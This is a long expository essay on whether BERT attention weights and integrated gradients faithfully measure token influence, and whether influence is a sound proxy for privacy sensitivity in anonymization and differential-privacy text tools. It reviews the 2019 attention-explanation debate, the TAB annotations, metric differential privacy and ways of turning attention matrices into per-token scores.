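# Attention weights and integrated gradients as measures of token influence, and their use as proxies for privacy sensitivity

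## Token influence and privacy sensitivity in BERT-style models

Attention weights and integrated gradients are two ways of scoring how much each word of a text matters to a language model such as BERT. Researchers use the scores mostly to explain a model's predictions, but some privacy tools use them to choose which words to hide, replace or cover with random noise before anyone else sees the text. This works only if the words that matter most to the model are also the words that expose a person.

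For each word in the sentence "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor", we can ask whether it changes the model's output and whether it exposes Marta Kowalczyk.

A word's influence is how much the model's output changes when the word is changed or removed. Suppose the model is a sentiment classifier that gives the message a 0.93 probability of being negative. Removing "terrible" might lower that probability to 0.60, while changing "Kowalczyk" to "Hansen" might not affect it at all. "Terrible" would then rank first in influence and the surname near the bottom. A word's privacy sensitivity is how much it helps a reader identify a person or learn a private fact. The surname, the town and the tremor are all sensitive in this sense, while "terrible" hardly is.

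If the same patient's sentence were given to a classifier that routes messages to hospital departments, "tremor" would probably become the most influential word, and it is also the private fact. Influence depends on the model and the chosen output, while sensitivity depends on the person and on what a reader already knows. How often the most influential words are also the sensitive ones is an empirical question.

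### How BERT processes a sentence

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a list of 30,000. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare words into several word pieces. "Kowalczyk" might become "ko", "##wal", "##cz" and "##yk", where the double hash marks a piece that continues a word. The list tends to lack unusual surnames and the names of small places, so a score for the most identifying words often has to combine the scores of several pieces. The tokenizer also adds special tokens that correspond to no word: a classification marker (CLS) at the front and a separator (SEP) after each sentence or passage.

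BERT looks up an embedding vector for each token, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence in the input. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, each vector has 768 numbers, and the summed vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which mix information between positions.

The formula for a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture:

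softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. In BERT-base, each of these vectors has d = 64 numbers because the 12 heads divide the 768 dimensions among them. Row i of QKᵀ holds the dot products of position i's query with every key. The head divides these products by √d to keep them from getting too large. If the components of the queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that products of that size push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

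The softmax turns each row of scaled scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, multiplies them by another matrix, adds the result to the input vector, and passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network.

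A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 tables of attention weights per text. For an input of 15 tokens, that is 144 × 225 = 32,400 weights. Nothing in the definition of an attention weight makes it a measure of influence. A weight sets how much of one value vector enters a mixture, but it does not show how later layers use that mixture or what the vector contains. After the first layer, the vector at "tremor" already contains information from "terrible" and "Kowalczyk".

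Devlin and colleagues trained BERT's 110 million parameters on two tasks. For the first, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask token, and trained the model to recover the originals. For the second, the model had to tell whether one passage followed another. To build a classifier, they added one matrix on top of the final CLS vector and trained the whole model further on labelled examples. The probability that such a classifier assigns to a class is a typical target output, the number that an attribution score is supposed to explain.

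BERT is an encoder, so each position can attend to every other position, to its left or right. GPT-style generative models are decoders. They set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and they output probabilities for the next token. In a ten-token text, a decoder's first token can receive attention from all ten positions, but its last token can receive it only from itself. Summing the attention each token receives therefore favours early tokens, whatever they mean. BERT's architecture does not have this bias. BERT also does not predict a next token, so anyone computing an attribution score for it has to choose a target output.

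### Gradients with respect to an embedding

BERT computes attention weights as it processes a text, but the gradient of a target output F takes an extra step. Words are discrete, so F can't be differentiated with respect to a word such as "Røros", which can't be changed by a small amount. The word's embedding, however, is a list of 768 numbers, and F has a partial derivative with respect to each of them. These derivatives form the gradient, a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding. A small change to the embedding changes F by approximately the dot product of the gradient and that change. In two dimensions, for example, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a change of (0.1, 0.2) raise F by about 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

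The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas influence concerns a large one, the removal of a word. Suppose the classifier ends in the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is p(1 − p), and "terrible" alone raises z from 0 to 5. Removing the word lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5, but the slope at z = 5 is under 0.007, compared with 0.25 at z = 0. The gradient at the real input can therefore be close to zero for the word that determined the result. Integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up gradients along a path from an "empty" reference input to the real one.

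A word's influence score depends as much on the target, the model output being explained, as on the method. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) uses as its target a sum over BERT's averaged final vectors, which does not represent any class. A high score therefore means that the word changes this sum, and it has no direct bearing on sentiment, diagnosis or anything else a user might have in mind.

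### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An attribution score is faithful if it matches the model's actual dependence on its inputs, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two, and that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

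A hypothetical system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The same mistake is possible in privacy work. Someone who sees "Kowalczyk" at the top of a list of attention scores and accepts the ranking because it looks right has judged its plausibility, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

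The usual test of faithfulness is erasure. A researcher deletes the highest-scoring words and checks that the prediction changes, or deletes the lowest-scoring ones and checks that it does not. Such tests assume that words contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. It fails even for a phrase as simple as "not terrible", where the effect of deleting either word depends on the other. They also expected every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

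*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a newer definition with two conditions. Scores are faithful if they predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the altered inputs that those interventions produce. The second condition is a problem for BERT classifiers when a word is removed by replacing it with the mask token. That token appears only in pretraining, not in fine-tuning on labelled texts, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word.

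Researchers have not agreed on a test. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that each available measure is a proxy with its own assumptions, that conclusions vary between tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

Even a perfectly faithful score measures only influence, not privacy sensitivity. A tool that protects words in order of attention assumes both that attention tracks influence and that influence tracks sensitivity. Either assumption can be false when the other is true, and faithfulness tests check only the first.

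### What makes a word sensitive

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2022) labels sensitivity word by word in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students did the labeling. Each received a document and the name of one person to protect. They marked every phrase containing personal information and gave it a type, such as person, place or date. Then they decided whether the phrase had to be masked, flagged confidential content, and linked different mentions of the same thing. Finally, pairs of students reviewed a share of each other's work and, when in doubt, tried to find the person on the web.

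The scheme distinguishes three kinds of sensitive content:

- A direct identifier is unique to one person, like a full name, a phone number or a home address.
- An indirect identifier, which the benchmark calls a quasi-identifier, is a fact that outsiders may know and that singles nobody out alone but can do so in combination: a birth date, an employer, a town.
- A confidential attribute could harm the person or expose them to discrimination. The benchmark uses five categories: beliefs, politics, sex life and orientation, ethnicity, and health.

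Confidentiality is a separate label, so a confidential phrase may also be an indirect identifier, or it may not be an identifier at all. In the example sentence, "Marta Kowalczyk" is a direct identifier, "Røros" is an indirect one, and "tremor" is a confidential health attribute. The next table gives the proportions the students found for the types closest to these words, with dates for comparison.

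| Type of phrase | Mentions | Direct | Indirect | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person names | 24,322 | 17.2% | 65.1% | 1.7% |
| Places | 9,982 | 0.01% | 69.2% | 0.2% |
| Demographic attributes, including diagnoses | 8,683 | 0.01% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Dates and times | 53,668 | 0.04% | 89.6% | 1.0% |
| All eight types | 155,006 | 4.4% | 63.4% | 3.4% |

The figure for names in the "direct" column is low because judgments mention lawyers, officials and relatives as well as the applicant, and the students masked those other names only where they could lead back to the person being protected. The same name can therefore be a direct identifier in one document and harmless in another. Attention weights and gradients are computed from a text and a model, neither of which contains information about whom to protect.

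A word's sensitivity also varies with the annotator and the rest of the document. The students masked 67.9% of phrases on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points between annotators, and their chance-corrected agreement on the kind of identifier was only 0.46 when the phrases had to match exactly. Some of this variation is subjective, but Pilán and colleagues stress that a document can also have several valid sets of masks. If a town and a birth date identify someone only as a pair, hiding either one is enough, so the town's sensitivity depends on whether the date is masked.

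How much a detail identifies someone also depends on how rare it is. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve anonymization tools on synthetic texts whose details followed US census statistics. They used those statistics to estimate how many real people would fit the facts an attacker could still infer, and counted a person as re-identified when fewer than five would. They cite the older finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, and note that living in Rhode Island leaves fewer candidates than living in California. By this reasoning, "Kowalczyk", one of the most common surnames in Poland, identifies a person far more precisely next to "Røros" than next to "Warsaw".

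The same experiments show how much sensitive content a word list misses. Re-identification risk after anonymization was 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they had unusual spellings or formats. When the text only implied an attribute, most tools did not lower the risk. If a reader infers a fact from a whole paragraph, no single word can be given a score for it.

### Differential privacy for text

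Masking requires choosing which words to hide. Differential privacy instead randomizes the released text and limits how strongly it may depend on the original. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the central version, in which a trusted party holds a database and adds noise to its answers to queries, so that the answers look nearly the same with or without any one person's record. Text tools mostly use the local version, in which users randomize their own words before sending them.

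Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, state the local condition for words. Let M be the random procedure that replaces a word. For any two possible input words x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. Suppose "Røros" comes out as "Bergen" with probability 0.02. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is 2.72, so every other word in the vocabulary, even "terrible", must also come out as "Bergen" with probability at least 0.02/2.72 = 0.0074. An attacker who thought two input words equally likely can then be at most 73% sure of the right one after seeing the output. The limit is 52% at ε = 0.1 and 99.3% at ε = 5.

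Under this condition, any word must have a real chance of being replaced by any other. The few words close in meaning to the original are outnumbered by tens of thousands of others, so the text loses meaning. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake et al., 2019) therefore uses metric differential privacy, which was developed for hiding locations on a map. It replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between the two words' embeddings. At ε = 1, the output probabilities for two towns at distance 0.5 may differ by a factor of at most 1.65, while those for a town and an adjective at distance 4 may differ by a factor of up to 55. The procedure therefore hides which town it was much better than it hides that the word was a town.

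Their mechanism looks up the word's embedding, adds random noise with density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise vector, and outputs the word nearest to the result. In n dimensions, the length of the noise follows a gamma distribution with mean n/ε. For 300-dimensional embeddings, the mean is 300 at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 10, which is one reason why budgets that would look unsafely large in the standard setting are common here. Feyisetan and colleagues do not claim guarantees in the classical sense. The neighbours of "tremor" in embedding space are also likely to be other symptoms, so a reader can still learn from a replacement that the woman is ill, even when the mechanism satisfies the bound exactly.

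An ε under the metric definition means little without its metric. Doubling the length of every embedding doubles all distances, so the same ε permits twice the privacy loss. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) requires the metric and its scale to accompany ε, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) warns against comparing values across metrics, normalizations and units. Even under the standard local definition, ε is a loose guide because it limits only the worst-case privacy loss, and systems differ greatly in how close they come to that limit. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six text-rewriting systems on a review whose author begged readers not to share a name or e-mail address. At a nominal ε of 1,000, one system returned the review almost verbatim and another returned a string of unrelated words.

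Basic composition extends the guarantees for single words to a whole document. If a procedure applies a budget of ε₁ to one word and ε₂ to another, the pair has a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, because the probabilities multiply and so the exponents add. Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025), in *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, give the example of ten words at ε each, for a total of 10ε. In the metric version, the bound is the sum of the word distances, each multiplied by its word's budget.

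A uniform split of a document budget of 8 gives each of the example sentence's eight words 1. To protect the private words more, someone could give 0.25 each to "Marta", "Kowalczyk", "Røros" and "tremor", and 1.75 to each of the other four. The total is still 8, so the formal guarantee for the document is the same. But the guarantee would also be the same if "Kowalczyk" got 5 and "terrible" got 0.1, as long as the total was 8, because composition depends only on the sum. Which words get the most protection depends on the scores used to split the budget.

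Meisenbacher and colleagues justify splitting the privacy budget unevenly on the grounds that "Not all parts of a document are equally private", which the court annotations support. Their methods for finding the private parts are more debatable. One of the five detects names, places and organizations, which targets identifiers fairly directly. Another removes each word in turn and measures how far the text's embedding moves. They take a larger shift as a sign that the word is more identifiable and needs more protection, which assumes that influence indicates sensitivity. Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes extend this assumption to BERT in their 2026 experiments, where they use attention weights and integrated gradients to divide the budget.

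## The 2019 experiments on whether attention explains predictions

Three papers from 2019 tested whether a high attention weight means that a word influenced the prediction. They mostly tested recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, which are simpler than BERT. An encoder produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The usual encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the words one at a time in each direction, carrying information from one word to the next. The attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer turns that average into a prediction.

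This design produces one weight per word, so researchers don't have to decide how to combine 144 tables of weights, as they do with BERT-base. As in BERT, though, the encoder has already mixed information from different words, so each weight belongs to a position in the text and only loosely to the word there.

### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, hospital records and several question-answering and inference tasks.

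They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure was the size of the output's derivative with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure was the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

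The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, no recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
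| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a model in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Attention agreed much better with the gradient in this model, which suggests that the disagreement arises when the encoder combines information from different words. Gradient and leave-one-out scores also agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

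Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept this but note that the noise should have lowered τ just as much in the other comparisons. They leave open the possibility that attention correctly identifies the few most important words and misranks only the rest. That would matter for a privacy tool that hides only the top few words.

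To test the second expectation, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, where the model attended strongly to "waste", the median change was 0.006.

They then used an optimizer to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In the same film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

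The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the discharge summary determine the prediction. Those words would also be the private ones, so attention may look like a better guide to privacy on a task like this than it is in general.

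Very different attention weights can give the same prediction because, in a two-class model, the prediction depends only on the sum Σ αₜsₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight at position t and sₜ is the score the output layer would give to that hidden state alone. Suppose three hidden states have scores of 2, 3 and 4. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a sum of 3, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both produce a probability of 0.95, although the middle word has 80% of the attention in the first case and none in the second.

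### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their importance to the prediction, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They trained six kinds of model on each of four datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted by topic, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating. Half of the models had one attention layer over all the words. The others were hierarchical, and the tests covered only their last attention layer, which combined sentences into a document.

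The simplest test compared the effect of removing the most attended item with the effect of removing another item at random. An item was removed by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Removing the most attended item usually changed the output probabilities more, but often the two effects were nearly the same, even when the two items' weights differed by as much as 0.4.

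They also counted how often a removal changed the predicted class. With the hierarchical recurrent model on Yahoo Answers, in 8.7% of texts the class changed when the top-weighted item was removed but not when the random one was, and the reverse happened in 1.3%, so the top weight carries some information. In most texts, neither removal changed the class (89.6% on Yahoo Answers, 84.2% on IMDb, 87.1% on Amazon and 87.7% on Yelp). Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually weigh ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sports can mention sports in several sentences.

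For their main test, they removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should happen early. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by the weight multiplied by that gradient.

Removing by attention order took fewer removals to change the predicted class than removing in random order, but often more than removing by gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Every order needed many removals, and for several combinations of model, dataset and order,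 at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until nearly everything had been removed.

Whether attention is a worse guide than the gradient depends on how many items are removed. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item ranked highest by attention changed the class more often than removing only the item ranked highest by the gradient. The gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several removals to change the class.

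The type of encoder also affected these results. Models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words changed their predictions after far fewer removals than models with recurrent encoders, and models with no encoder changed soonest. In the models with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. Zeroing the attention weight at "tremor" in such a model removes the hidden state at that position, but neighbouring states may still contain information about the word.

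### The case against changing weights after training

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. Their main objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, and its parameters were trained together with the model's other parameters. Jain and Wallace cut that connection and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the output layer reduces 179 numbers to one, and unsurprisingly many weightings lead to the same result.

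They also deny that an explanation has to be the only one, so the existence of other weightings does not make the one the attention layer learned false. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated both points, acknowledging that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer's own parameters and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on LSTM classifiers. As a control, they trained models whose attention weights were all equal. If these do as well as ordinary models, the attention layer contributes nothing that could explain a prediction. With equal weights, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. It fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the model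 separates business from world news. They dropped these two news tasks, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes the dataset with Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, but the general pattern of low correlations remains, since those on diabetes and anemia were also below 0.5.

To measure how much attention varies by chance, they next trained the same model from eight random starting points and compared the weights. On SST, the weights hardly depended on the starting point. In the diabetes task, the weights for texts in the no-diabetes class differed widely from run to run, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. This variation is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights, because retraining the same model could change the ranking of tokens in the same text.

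They then trained an adversary, a second classifier that imitated the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights as far as possible from the first one's. Its loss was the difference between the predictions minus λ times the divergence between the weights, so a larger λ put more emphasis on different weights. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1 score, but at 0.646 it fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Attention was therefore easy to manipulate, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

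Their diagnostic test used the LSTM's attention weights in a much simpler classifier, which processes each word independently of its neighbours and then averages the results using these fixed weights. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should improve the simple classifier's performance. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
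|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple classifier learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse except on anemia. So the ordinary weights are not arbitrary, but this only tests whether they are useful to a different model. The LSTM could assign sensible weights to words and still base its prediction on evidence that its encoder had spread elsewhere, as Serrano and Smith's removals suggest.

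Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is a good answer to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. It is weaker against Serrano and Smith's experiments, which also changed weights after training but compared several orders of removing them under the same conditions.

### Different meanings of "explanation"

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the output. They argue that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading if the model could put most of its attention on "was" instead and produce the same output. Serrano and Smith wanted a ranking whose top few items would be the ones the decision depended on.

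Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. If it only has to be a plausible account of a decision, several explanations can be acceptable at once, and only people can judge them. If it has to be faithful, they accept that finding very different weights for the same prediction is a real problem, and they say their own adversarial models should concern anyone who expects attention to provide one true interpretation. On faithfulness, the two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

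A privacy tool that ranks words by attention needs the attention weights to be a faithful explanation of the model's prediction. If a different ranking explained the prediction equally well, the tool would protect different words depending on which ranking it used.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observed that researchers in the debate mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, were designed to provide one. These include gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, methods that pass relevance backwards through the layers, and methods that remove words.

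Their technical argument is that such methods usually cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the chosen output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. They also point out that researchers were judging attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model.

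They argue only that attention is the wrong tool for finding influential words, and for LSTM classifiers I see little evidence against this in the 2019 results. They do not claim that attribution methods are reliable in general. Some give unintuitive results, removing words can create unfamiliar inputs, and scoring words separately misses how they act together. They also consider attention worth studying for its role in the model, and possibly useful to people with other goals.

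### Attention and informative hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) changed the question again in the strongest later defence of attention in these simple models, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They tested whether the hidden states that receive the most attention also contain the most information about the output. For each text, they ranked the hidden states by attention weight. They then pooled states of the same rank across all texts and grouped similar states into clusters to estimate each rank's mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Finally, they compared the attention ranking with the information ranking, using a version of τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

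The result depended on the attention formula. The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, the kind used in Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTMs, and 0.92 when the encoder was also a bidirectional LSTM. It was 0.74 for a deeper variant and only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the family that includes BERT's attention. The dot-product version in these classification tests had no separate query for each position, so the 0.45 figure does not directly apply to BERT.

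The agreement came from the attention layer, which had learned to find the informative states. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, τ stayed about the same or rose slightly, but when they froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, it fell by 0.71 on SST and 1.23 on diabetes. They also trained adversarial models using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and τ fell by at most 0.09, so even models with very different attention weights attended to their own informative states.

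This supports the view that weights make sense only together with the model that computed them, but it doesn't show that they work as scores for words. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis starts from the hidden states and leaves out the link back to the input. Because they pooled states across texts, their τ describes ranks on average and could be high even if the ranking for a particular text is poor. They found the order least reliable when the weights were close together, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

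*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) points to the same mechanism. In that paper, training an LSTM to make its hidden states less alike raised the Pearson correlation between attention and integrated gradients on SST from 0.62 to 0.79. If the hidden states are nearly identical, it makes little difference which of them gets the attention.

### Which results hold for transformers

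Developers still use attention weights widely to debug transformers, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), but some of this evidence does not carry over to those models. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues repeated the equal-weights control on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The LSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five datasets. DistilBERT lost 18 points on MNLI and 10 on SNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, but only 1 to 2 on the sentiment tasks. A transformer has no recurrent encoder, so it relies on attention to carry information between positions, and equal weights hurt accuracy most on tasks that require comparing two sentences.

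The correlation argument also changes on DistilBERT. To get one score per token, they combined the model's layers with a method called attention rollout. The average τ between attention and five attribution methods was 0.17, close to the 0.18 for the LSTM. But the attribution methods also agreed much less with each other, with an average τ of 0.11 on DistilBERT compared with 0.43 on the LSTM, excluding pairs of closely related methods. Jain and Wallace's argument relied on attention disagreeing with measures that otherwise agreed, and on DistilBERT those measures no longer agreed.

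Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between rankings is a poor test of any explanation, because several different rankings could be equally faithful. In a fuller version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), they suggest asking people whether the explanations match human intuition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

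The comparison between attention and integrated gradients is the most relevant to privacy tools, because some tools offer both. On DistilBERT, their τ was 0.18 on IMDb and 0.05 on SST-2, a version of the film-review sentences. A τ of 0.05 means the two methods rank about 53% of token pairs in the same order. Two tools that differed only in this choice would protect quite different words. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which method better reflects how much the model depends on each token.

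In a more recent experiment on generative transformers, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. At the strongest setting they checked, those tokens received 16–24% more attention. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve significantly, and in OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances cancelled out gains at short ones. Yet replacing the prepositions in OPT's input clearly hurt its predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, and that the amount of attention they receive matters much less.

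I would not put much weight on this. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they changed the weights of models not trained to work with the change, a procedure Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticized. They also say the results of a name-recall test ran against what attention would predict. But LLaMA's attention fell off faster with distance than OPT's, and LLaMA also recalled fewer names, which is the direction one would expect if attention mattered.

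Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) provide better evidence in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They tested attention directly against the effects of removing parts of the input, using Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. Averaging the attention weights over all heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, and earlier work had found that this average worked well for some models and badly for others.

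They then gave each attention head its own coefficient and learned the coefficients from 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples. On new texts, the weighted sum of attention performed as well as methods that need many removals for every text. It also consistently beat the plain size of the gradient, though they did not test integrated gradients. Computing it was more than eight times as fast as the backward pass that a gradient requires. These results weaken Bastings and Filippova's claim that there is no good reason to use attention, at least for someone able to do the training.

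Attention in these models therefore contains information about influence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 64,000 runs of the model to learn which heads to rely on. A plain average gives every head equal weight. In one of their examples, a head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three field-goal distances that the model was reporting, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the same text.

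## Reading word scores from BERT's attention matrices

BERT-base produces 144 matrices of attention weights for every text, but a privacy tool needs one score per token. The tool's developer has to choose which heads, layers and rows to use, and these choices affect which words score highest.

### From 144 matrices to one list

In each matrix, row i contains the weights that position i gives to all tokens, and column j contains the weights that token j receives. The simplest way to reduce the matrices to a list of scores is this:

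1. Average the 12 matrices within each layer.
2. Average the 12 resulting matrices across layers.
3. Take the mean of each column, which is the attention that token receives.
4. Drop the special tokens.
5. Divide the remaining scores by their total, so that they sum to 1 again.

Suppose a text has only three positions, "terrible", "tremor" and the separator (SEP), and the first two steps give this matrix:

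| | to "terrible" | to "tremor" | to SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "terrible" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| from "tremor" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| from SEP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Column mean** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Removing SEP and rescaling the remaining scores to sum to 1 changes 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33. The rescaled scores look decisive even though they come from only 30% of the attention.

Averaging each row instead would be an easy mistake to miss. Every row sums to 1, so each mean is 1/3 here and 1/n in a text of n tokens. A tool that split a privacy budget according to these means would give every token the same share, whatever the text, and would run without an error message.

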